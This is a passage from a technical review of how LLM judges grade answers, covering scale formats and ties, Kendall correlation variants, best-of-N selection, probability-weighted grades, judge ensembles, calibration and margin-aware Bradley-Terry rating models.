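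*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes a similar bias, in which a model often produces certain scores whatever the input. Ties also occur because grades bunch near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) attributes this bunching to grading answers one at a time, since most answers look strong when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

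The choice of format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie rates, and the choice of judge for only 0.4%. This is partly because a scale with two levels must produce ties in at least half of all random pairs. The result also depends on how the grade is extracted from the judge's output. Gondara and colleagues kept only the most probable grade. Averaging the grades, weighted by the judge's probabilities, would have made even the coarse scales almost continuous.

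The extra levels carried some information. All three judges picked the answer GPT-4 graded highest more often on the 0–100 scale than on the 1–5 scale, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. However, this measures agreement with another model, not with human raters.

The tournament had the most effective levels but matched GPT-4 no better than the 0–100 scale did, at least partly because of position bias. The program ran each comparison only once and always put the answer listed earlier in the dataset first. Among prompts with four answers, Nemotron chose the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one 44.6% of the time, against 25% if position had no effect. When Nemotron compared an answer with itself, it called a tie only 42.3% of the time. Position bias can therefore add levels to the scores without adding information about quality.

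### Training on the selected answers

Gondara and colleagues also tested whether the format affects models trained on the answers a judge selects. For each format, they took the answer DeepSeek scored highest for each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each selection. They trained 66 models in all, including repeats and comparison groups, such as models trained on randomly chosen answers. Four other judges compared these models' answers to 300 new prompts with the answers GPT-4 had rated highest.

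Selecting by score usually worked better than selecting at random. At the 50% level, for example, the 1–5 scale raised the trained model's win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. But the experiment found no ordering among the formats, and no format beat another under more than one of the four judges. Yet the formats led to very different selections. At the 10% level, the selections from two formats had on average only 2% of their combined answers in common. Many different selections may have been good enough.

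The formats may still differ. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did worse than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 combinations of judge and selection level, though these results are not independent because all four judges assessed the same models. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller advantage for finer scales.

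### How a correlation can reward ties

Researchers often choose a format by checking how well its scores reproduce a reference ranking. Kendall's correlation does this by counting pairs of answers, but it has two common versions, and they treat ties differently. If C is the number of pairs in the right order, D the number in the wrong order and N the total,

τa = (C − D) / N

τb = (C − D) / √((N − T)(N − U))

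where T is the number of pairs the judge ties and U is the number tied in the reference. When a judge ties many pairs, τb divides by a smaller number, so the ties cost less.

Suppose a reference ranks four answers a, b, c and d, from best to worst. With a binary verdict, the judge accepts a, b and c and rejects d. On the 0–100 scale, it gives the four answers 90, 75, 80 and 40, which puts b and c in the wrong order.

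| | Accept or reject | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 3 | 5 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 0 | 1 |
| Tied pairs | 3 | 0 |
| τa | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| τb | 3/√(3 × 6) = 0.71 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Chance of selecting a | 1/3 | 1 |

Accept or reject is the better format by τb, although it finds the best answer only a third of the time. It is the worse format by τa. The same reversal happened with DeepSeek's scores in *The Format is the Filter*, where accept or reject had the highest τb of the five formats (0.55, against 0.52 for 0–100) and the lowest τa (0.22, against 0.38).

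If a program breaks ties at random, a tied pair is as likely to end up in the right order as in the wrong one, so on average it adds nothing to C − D, which is how τa counts it. A high τb can still be evidence that the distinctions a judge does make are reliable.

But τa gives a judge no credit for correctly calling a tie. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) propose using the share of pairs that the judge orders or ties correctly. In the example, this share is 50% on the accept-or-reject scale and 83% on the 0–100 scale.

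### Good correlations and poor choices

Even a measure without this problem can mislead if it pools answers to different prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* studied best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest grade. GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied.

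The selected answers achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, where 100% would mean always choosing the best answer. Yet GPT-5's grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference grades, which a team might well consider good enough.

The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in grades was between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got poor ones, and these differences made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference grades. Knowing which prompts have good answers does not help a system choose between two answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

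As an extreme example, suppose the reference grades are 90 and 88 for two answers to one prompt, and 40 and 38 for two answers to another. If a judge gives 85 to both answers to the first prompt and 45 to both answers to the second, its grades have a correlation of 0.999 with the reference grades, but it cannot choose between the two answers to either prompt.

Easy cases can also inflate the correlation. When the test included deliberately unhelpful answers, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

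Asking GPT-5 to compare answers directly recovered much of the loss. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of possible improvement captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with an unhelpful answer, which raised the overall results.

Direct comparison did worse than grading in a small test where the judge compared all six pairs among four answers:

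| Judge | Prompts | Improvement captured by grades | Improvement captured by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's grades did far better here than on the 5,000 prompts, so the test is weak evidence against comparisons. It still suggests that the large gain on single pairs may not carry over to choosing among several answers.

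Removing ties does not guarantee better choices. On 500 prompts, averaging five grades for each answer cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

A leaderboard can work with weaker grades than best-of-N selection because it averages over many prompts, so small differences can add up to a correct ranking. But a high overall correlation is not good evidence of a correct ranking, because differences between prompts can raise it, and those cancel out on the leaderboard too if every model answers the same prompts.

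### Changing the numbers on the scale

Scales differ in their range and end points as well as in their number of levels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales. They converted every grade to a common scale from 0 to 100:

converted grade = 100 × (grade − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Of the converted grades, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the grade the same answer received on the 0–5 scale, so the numbers on the scale do matter. The table shows average grades on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, and on the more open-ended prompts of Arena-Hard.

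| Scale | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 87.4 | 93.9 |
| −5 to 5 | 87.2 | 97.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 |

Going from a 0–10 scale to 0–1,000 hardly changed the average scores, but unusual ranges lowered them, especially on Arena-Hard. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of answers exactly 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, it gave 78.9% of answers the maximum, which converts to 100. The judge seems to have used 7 as its top grade because it is a round number, which would explain some of the drop.

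Telling the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer helped most on mathematics. With the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of MATH-500 grades more than 10 points from their 0–5 equivalents fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because fewer open-ended answers are clearly perfect.

The range affected some judges far more than others. When Kim and colleagues replaced the 0–5 scale with 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's grades moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Stronger judges were usually steadier. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found the same kind of sensitivity in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, and models from the same family had similar biases.

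These shifts matter less for a ranking if every model is graded on the same scale. Kim and colleagues graded eight models on six scales, and the order never changed on either MATH-500 or Arena-Hard, but the gaps between the models did. The 0.74–1.48 scale lowered the average Arena-Hard grade by 9.8 points, and several of the lower-ranked models lost more than the others. Grades from different scales are therefore not comparable, even after conversion.

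### Is any scale best?

Comparing scales shows that grades change with the scale, but not which scale is most accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared judges' grades with human ratings of sentiment in more than 500 sentences and of toxicity in more than 500. They tested ten judges with four scales and three levels of prompt detail, and converted all grades to a 1–7 scale.

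| Scale | Average error, sentiment | Average error, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The finer scales had slightly smaller errors. Some of this advantage may come from rounding, since the human ratings are averages that usually fall between whole numbers.

The −3 to 3 scale has as many levels as the 1–7 scale but did worse on toxicity, where it raised ratings by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat zero as "neutral", when on this scale it means moderately toxic. More detailed prompts reduced the problem. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, but the typical change was 0.07 when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded.

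A finer scale is not always more accurate. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges grade 150 items from six benchmarks. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 when two sets of grades are identical), was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Everyone could use fractions on all three scales, so the experiment tests the effect of a scale's range rather than how many levels it has.

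The best range also depended on the task. The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement on four benchmarks, but 0–100 was best for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 0–10 was best on MT-Bench. With only 25 items from each benchmark, some of these differences could be due to chance.

No judge was best on every scale. Across the 12 combinations of scale and prompt that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, five judges ranked first at least once on sentiment and six on toxicity. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on the seven-point sentiment scales but between eighth and tenth on 0–100. Averaging the grades of three different judges reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 37% on sentiment and 35% on toxicity.

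## Can the judge's own probabilities supply the missing gradations?

Even on a fine scale, many ties occur because the software keeps only the judge's most probable grade. If the software can read the probabilities of the other grades too, it can average all the grades, weighted by their probabilities, which makes scores on a nine-point scale nearly continuous.

### The mean instead of the likeliest grade

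If p(k) is the probability of the token for grade k, the mean grade is

mean = Σ k p(k) / Σ p(k)

where both sums run over the grades on the scale. The division corrects for any probability the judge gave to tokens that are not grades. Suppose a judge grades three answers to the same prompt from 1 to 9:

| Answer | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Likeliest grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% | 55% | 35% | 8 | 8.25 |
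| B | 15% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 8 | 7.45 |
| C | 0% | 45% | 15% | 40% | 7 | 7.95 |

A and B have the same most likely grade, but their means differ by 0.8 points. C's mean is half a point higher than B's, even though B's most likely grade is higher than C's.

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) is an early method that uses this average. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes out evaluation steps and then grades the answer from 1 to 5, and a program weights each grade by its probability. With GPT-4 as the judge, *G-Eval* reached a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries, well above earlier methods. That figure is for the whole method, so it does not show how much the averaging contributed.

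Wang and colleagues compared the mean of a judge's verdict distribution with its most likely verdict. Their judges were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained for judging. The test pairs came from RewardBench and from the MT-Bench pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. The models graded the two answers separately, graded both in one prompt, or picked a winner, each with and without writing an explanation first. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, but many of these cases reuse the same pairs, so they are not 120 independent tests.

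When responses were graded separately, almost all of the mean grade's advantage over the most likely grade came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o graded without giving an explanation, its most likely grades tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. The mean was 72% accurate on those pairs, while a tie counts as 50%. Breaking the ties should add about 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual rise was 7.1. Where the most likely grades differed, they were about as accurate as the means.

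On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both responses in 21% of pairs. The mean grade, weighted by the judge's probabilities, was 62% accurate on those ties. Llama's most likely grades tied on 45% of pairs, and its mean grade was 71% accurate on them. Offering 99 grades instead of nine did not make the mean more accurate on RewardBench for either judge.

### Explaining before grading

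Researchers often ask a judge to explain its assessment before giving a grade. Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that this usually made separate grades less accurate, especially when the program used the mean. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Judge | Likeliest grade, with explanation | Likeliest grade, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
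| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points when the score was the likeliest grade, and by 6.5 points when the score was the mean grade. This is probably because an explanation commits the judge to one reading of the answer. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of noticing an error, and would grade the answer 4 if it noticed and 8 if it did not. If it grades the answer immediately, it might put 40% on 4 and 60% on 8, for a mean of 6.4. If it first writes an explanation that overlooks the error, nearly all the probability moves to 8, and the mean no longer reflects the judge's uncertainty.

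The measured spreads fit this account. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade for a RewardBench answer averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Averaging over many different explanations might restore the lost spread, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

Explanations did help the smaller judges when they had to pick a winner directly. Without explanations, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Comparing two answers is harder than grading one, so for these judges the benefit of reasoning probably outweighed the loss of spread in their probabilities. The study used only one explanation prompt for each format and tested no judges trained to reason at length, so its results may not apply to current reasoning models.

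A judge can also give its explanation after the score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that OLMo2-32B agreed more closely with human annotations when it scored first. Scoring first also shortened each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10, because the program needed only the score.

### Do probabilities make a judge more consistent?

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities to reduce two kinds of inconsistency. In the first, the grades a judge gives two answers separately disagree with its direct comparison of them. In the second, its comparisons conflict with one another, as when A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, or when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie.

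For grades, the method asks for a score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, takes the probability-weighted mean and converts it back to the original five-point scale. For comparisons, it adds up the probability of each outcome over the two presentation orders and picks the largest total. For example:

| Outcome | A shown first | B shown first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 80% | 40% | 120% |
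| Tie | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| B wins | 15% | 50% | 65% |

The cautious rule would record a tie here, but the merged probabilities give the win to A.

With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of pairs where grades and comparisons conflicted fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. The share of five-answer groups containing inconsistent comparisons fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. These large reductions are weaker evidence of better judgment than they appear.

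*TrustJudge* also proves that keeping only the most likely grade discards information, since two different probability distributions can share a most likely grade but have different means. A and B in the first table are an example. The theorem does not prove that the answer with the higher mean is better. The mean also discards information, since a 100% chance of 8 has the same mean as a 50% chance each of 7 and 9.

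The conflict measure favours finer scores too. It counts a conflict whenever the two grades are equal but the comparison has a winner, even though equal grades on a five-point scale may only mean that the gap is too small for the scale to show. Suppose a judge assesses 100 pairs:

- On 22 pairs, the grades are equal but the comparison has a winner.
- On three pairs, the grades are equal and the comparison is a tie.
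- On two pairs, the grades and the comparison contradict each other in some other way.
- On the other 73 pairs, they agree.

The conflict rate is 24%. If a coin toss broke every tie between grades, half of the 22 conflicts would disappear on average, but the three agreed ties would become conflicts, so the rate would fall to 11 + 3 + 2 = 16%. The coin tosses add no information, yet the improvement is almost as large as the one *TrustJudge* reports. Finer scores therefore lower this measure automatically as long as the comparison has a winner in more than two thirds of the pairs with equal grades.

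Coin tosses may not explain the whole reduction. *TrustJudge* also tested versions that count small differences as ties, and its method kept its advantage over a range of thresholds. But most of the improvement came from probability weighting in general, since a version of G-Eval's scoring had already lowered the conflict rate for Llama-3.1-70B to 15.77%. In a test of three smaller judges on eight kinds of task, the conflict rate averaged 23.3% for ordinary grades, 20.1% for G-Eval and 20.6% for TrustJudge.

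The other measure has a similar problem with ties. Suppose three answers deserve 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and a judge cannot detect gaps smaller than half a point. It ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefers the third to the first. *TrustJudge* counts this as an inconsistency, although any judge with limited precision will produce such results, and a judge that always preferred the longer answer would produce almost none. The baseline records a tie whenever the judge's preference reverses between the two orders, which creates many more of these cases.

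Tests against human-checked references show smaller gains. The share of comparisons that matched the reference rose from 80.42% to 81.61% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 72.06% to 78.91% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Every tie counts as wrong, so breaking ties at random would also raise these shares. With the 70B model, TrustJudge's grades were closer to the reference than the ordinary grades in 51.77% of cases on the five-point scale and 54.53% on the 100-point scale.

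### Other signals inside the judge

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested two alternatives to the mean grade. One asks the judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The other trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict quality from the model's internal activations. All three methods always give the same input the same score, whereas written grades can vary from run to run. When 12 judges graded answers ten times each with random sampling, even the most consistent judges gave their most common grade only 70–80% of the time.

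The table shows average accuracy on ten sets of answer pairs, with ties between written grades broken at random. The study trained probes for only three of these judges.

| Judge | Written grade, 1–10 | Mean grade | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
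| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The mean grade helped three judges, lowered Qwen3's accuracy by ten points and failed completely for Prometheus, which did not follow the instruction to output only a number. Developers therefore need to test the method on each judge before relying on it. Probes worked for both Qwen3 and Prometheus, so the models' activations contained information about quality that was missing from their output probabilities. But a probe needs training data and access to the model's internals.

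For the three judges that benefited, the mean grade matched reference ratings of single answers about as well as the written grade did, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.64 for the mean and 0.59 to 0.63 for the written grade. The mean helped when judges ranked answers from 22 models to the same prompt. For Llama 3.3, it raised the correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking from 0.30 to 0.45. This suggests that the extra information mainly helps to separate similar answers.

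### Merging several judges

Probabilities also let a confident judge have more influence than an uncertain one. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the distributions of six small judges before calculating a mean. For each possible grade, it raises each judge's probability to a power that depends on the judge's weight, then multiplies the results together. It then rescales these products to add up to 1. A small neural network sets the weights separately for each answer.

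Suppose one judge puts 90% on grade 4 and 10% on grade 2, and another puts 40% on grade 4 and 60% on grade 2. Their mean grades are 3.8 and 2.8, and the average of the two is 3.3. Another way to weight the judges equally is to multiply their probabilities for each grade and take the square root, which gives 0.60 for grade 4 and 0.24 for grade 2. After rescaling these to sum to 1, grade 4 has 71% and the merged mean is 3.42, slightly closer to the more confident judge's mean.

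The first test covered ten combinations of dataset and grading scale. The average Spearman correlation with human grades was 0.383, against 0.304 for the same six judges with equal weights. The best single judge for each combination averaged 0.341, but the confidence interval for the difference from 0.383 included zero. With six more combinations, the average advantage over the best single judge was 0.039, with a one-sided p-value of 0.009. Several combinations share data, so this evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

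*JudgeMoE* also measured how much each kind of output contributed:

| Information from each judge | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Likeliest grade | 0.263 |
| Mean grade | 0.310 |
| Both | 0.367 |
| Both, plus other summaries of the probabilities | 0.378 |

Using the mean grade instead of the most likely grade provided most of the improvement, and the final gain of about 0.01 was not statistically significant. Adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes, and the six judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78. Multiplying the judges' probabilities also lets one bad judge badly distort the result, because any grade to which it assigns a probability near zero gets a very low merged probability. On one translation task, keeping only two judges and retraining raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.16.

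### Getting the probabilities

Developers can read all of an open model's probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models may provide only some of them or none. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that one commercial service returns probabilities for only the 20 likeliest tokens. Twenty tokens are enough for a yes-or-no verdict but may leave out part of a 100-point scale.

Scores with several digits can also be misread if the judge writes them as more than one token. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o grade from 0 to 100 and treats each number as one token. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote numbers one digit at a time. A program that read only the first token would have recorded 85 as 8, and the study's quality threshold would then have rejected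 every answer without reporting an error. The study went back to using written scores, which were mostly round numbers.

If the probabilities are unavailable, a program can estimate them by asking for the grade repeatedly. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) ran its judge 20 times for this purpose. GPT-4o's single grades had a standard deviation of 0.8 points when it gave no explanations. With that spread, the mean of 20 grades has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 0.25, which is too large to settle many close comparisons. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) collects more grades for the answers whose grades vary most, which cut evaluation time by about half compared with grading every answer equally often.

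A leaderboard that averages grades over many prompts may not need repeated sampling. One randomly sampled grade has the same expected value as the mean grade, so its errors tend to cancel out across prompts. The most likely grade lacks this property because it leaves out the same information every time.

### Confidence and preference strength

A judge's probabilities also may not match how often it is right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared the two on 490 pairs. Where the token probabilities put answer A's chance of being better at 98% on average, A was better in only 61% of cases, and where they put it at 3%, A was better in 31%. Probabilities that the judge was asked to state in words were closer, with an average error of 0.12 across five probability ranges, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.

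*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also describes LLM judges as overconfident, and trains probes on their internal activations to estimate the chance that a judgment is correct. The spread of a judge's probabilities correlates only weakly with disagreement among people, at most 0.27 in the MT-Bench data of Wang and colleagues.

Overconfidence may not change which of two answers ranks first, but it can greatly exaggerate the gap between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 98% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 676 Elo points, and a 61% chance to a lead of only 78.

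Even a well-calibrated probability of winning does not measure how much better an answer is. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake, a judge could rightly be 99% sure which answer is better, although the difference is trivial. A 99% probability of winning corresponds to a lead of 798 Elo points.

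## How can preference strength enter the rating model?

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit does not use preference strength, even when a judge has recorded it as a score gap or a step on a scale. A leaderboard can include it by giving large wins more weight, predicting the size of a win as well as the winner, or replacing hard labels with soft targets. Each method requires deciding how much a large win should count. In the ten-prompt example, where A wins seven prompts by one point and B wins three by four points, that decision determines which model ranks first.

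### Counting large wins more than once

The simplest method multiplies each comparison's term in the log-likelihood by a weight w that depends on the margin:

L = Σ w [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

With two models, the best fit sets p, the predicted chance that A wins, to A's share of the total weight. If each four-point win counts three times, B has 9 wins to A's 7 and leads by 44 Elo points. Other weights give other answers:

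| Weight of a four-point win | Weighted record, A to B | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard labels) | 7–3 | +147 |
| 2 | 7–6 | +27 |
| 3 | 7–9 | −44 |
| 4 | 7–12 | −94 |

The leading model changes at a weight of 7/3. With a weight of 4, each win counts in proportion to its margin, so the model with the higher mean score leads.

Arena-Hard, which compares every model with one baseline, also counts large losses more heavily than small ones. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes its original version, which has 500 prompts and uses GPT-4-0314 as the baseline. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the model's answer with the baseline's on a five-step scale. It judges each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the verdicts into ratings, and the leaderboard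 reports these ratings as win rates against the baseline.

Arena says that the heavier penalty helped separate models, but its announcement does not give the size of the penalty. Among 20 models, 87.4% of pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench. The two benchmarks also use different prompts and judging formats, so this comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

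The effect of a weight also depends on how readily the judge calls a win decisive. Arena found that Claude 3 Opus was much more reluctant than GPT-4-Turbo to call one answer significantly better, especially in coding and mathematics, where it treated some serious errors as minor. If a more reluctant judge called only one of B's three wins decisive, triple weighting would give a record of 7–5, and A would lead by 58 points instead of trailing by 44.

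Weighting has two other drawbacks. It uses only the relative sizes of the wins, so a 7–3 record gives a 147-point rating lead whether all ten margins are one point or four. It can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Counting B's wins three times turns ten comparisons into 16, even though the judge has seen no new prompts. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 16²/34, or about 7.5 comparisons. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling the original prompts, not the repeated wins.

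### Margins in Elo updates

Some sports ratings include the margin of victory by changing the size of each Elo update:

R' = R + K g(m) (S − E)

Here m is the margin and g(m) is a multiplier that grows with it. As before, S is the result and E is the expected result. If K is small and there are many games, the ratings settle near the point where the updates cancel out. For two players, this point is the same as the weighted fit with w = g(m), so the choice of g matters in the same way.

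In the ten-prompt example, a multiplier equal to the margin would eventually put B about 94 rating points ahead. If the multiplier is instead g(m) = ln(1 + m), a one-point win counts 0.69 and a four-point win counts 1.61. A's wins add up to 4.85 and B's to 4.83, so their ratings end up within a point of each other. The logarithm limits the effect of very large wins, which is useful if a few extreme margins are mostly noise.

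Margin multipliers also widen rating gaps when favourites win by more than underdogs do. Suppose A wins 75% of its games against B, and A's wins get twice the multiplier of B's. The weighted record is 6 to 1, which gives A a lead of 311 points, whereas a 75% win rate alone would give 191. The ratings then overstate how often A wins. Some sports ratings reduce this problem by shrinking the multiplier when the favourite wins.

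### Predicting the size of a win

An ordered-outcome model predicts how often each step on the judge's scale will occur. Fang and colleagues cite Tutz (1986) and Agresti (1992) for ordinal versions of the Bradley–Terry model. In one common form, the judge perceives the rating gap d = a − b plus random noise, and reports a large win if the result is beyond a threshold τ. For a four-step scale without ties, the probabilities are

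P(A much better) = σ(d − τ)

P(A slightly better) = σ(d) − σ(d − τ)

P(B slightly better) = σ(d + τ) − σ(d)

P(B much better) = 1 − σ(d + τ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that A is better by any amount is σ(d), as in the ordinary model. A tie option adds another threshold on each side of zero. With only wins, ties and losses, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

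The program estimates τ from the verdicts, so nobody has to choose a weight. If a share h of the verdicts between equal models are "much better", then in a close contest a large win moves the rating (2 − h)/(1 − h) times as much as a slight one. The table applies this to the ten prompts, treating one-point wins as slight and four-point wins as large.

| Large wins between equal models (h) | Effect of a large win relative to a small one | A's lead in Elo points |
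|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | +23 |
| 30% | 2.4 | −6 |
| 50% | 3.0 | −24 |

A small win is close to a tie when large wins are common, so it gives little evidence about which model is better. When large wins are rare, a small win is almost as informative as an ordinary win, and a large win counts about twice as much. Fitting τ to the ten prompts alone gives h = 30% and puts B six points ahead. On a real leaderboard, the program would estimate τ from all pairs together.

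The rating model assumes that a single rating gap explains both how often a model wins and by how much. If A usually beats B, A should also have more of the large wins. The ten prompts violate this assumption, because A has most of the wins and B has all the large ones. The fitted gap is a compromise, and it predicts that A will win 49% of comparisons, although A won 70%. A poor fit like this is evidence that one number cannot describe the difference between two models.

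Another version predicts the score gap itself rather than a category. Fang and colleagues include such models in the same family as those for ties and ordinary wins and losses. The simplest one treats each gap as the difference between two ratings plus noise and fits the ratings by least squares. In the ten-prompt example, it puts B ahead by 0.5 points, the mean gap. This model needs no weight or threshold, but it assumes that a one-point gap means the same anywhere on the judge's scale.

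### Soft targets

A soft target replaces the hard label in the ordinary Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with a number q between 0 and 1:

L = Σ [q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

A narrow win might have a soft target of 0.6 and a clear win 0.9. At the best fit, each model's predicted wins equal the sum of its soft targets. In a balanced round robin, the ratings therefore rank models by their average soft target, just as ordinary ratings rank them by wins.

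One way to make a target from a score gap is q = σ(k × gap), where the slope k determines how quickly a larger gap approaches a certain win. With k = 0.5, a one-point win for A becomes 0.62 and a four-point loss becomes 0.12. The average over the ten prompts is (7 × 0.62 + 3 × 0.12)/10 = 0.47, so B leads by 20 Elo points. The result changes with the slope:

| Slope k | Target for a one-point win | Target for a four-point loss | A's lead in Elo points |
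|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 | −20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | +12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.0003 | +83 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | +147 |

The slope controls whether the ranking is closer to one based on mean scores or on wins. With a very small slope, the rating gap is roughly k times the mean score gap, so the model with the higher mean leads but the ratings are close together. With a very large slope, every win counts fully and the method becomes an ordinary fit. A and B change places at a slope of about 0.85.

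The ten prompts give no reason to prefer one slope over another. If human votes are available, a researcher could choose the slope whose predictions best match them. Kargi and Salinas tested soft targets on their Chatbot Arena comparisons, and the next section covers that test.

Unlike weighting, soft targets distinguish a record of small margins from a record of large ones. With k = 0.5, A's 7–3 record gives a rating lead of 34 points if every margin is one point and 109 if every margin is four.

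The usual formula for confidence intervals assumes that each result is 0 or 1, but soft targets usually vary less. In the ten-prompt example with k = 0.5, the formula overstates the variance of a result almost fivefold. Computing the intervals by resampling prompts avoids this problem.

### Probabilities as soft targets

A judge's probability that one answer is better can also serve as the soft target. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, credit this form of the model to Liusie and colleagues (2024), who called it a product of experts. Each comparison is an "expert" that supports some gaps between two items' ratings more than others. A probability of 0.7, for example, gives most support to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 logits and less to gaps further away. The ratings that maximise the product of this support across all comparisons also maximise L.

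Before the fit, Qian and colleagues average the probabilities from the two presentation orders to correct for position bias.

AlpacaEval, another benchmark with a single baseline, uses the same kind of information without a Bradley–Terry fit. As *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes the method, the judge chooses between two tokens that stand for the two answers, and the program reads their probabilities:

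q = P(token for the model) / [P(token for the model) + P(token for the baseline)]

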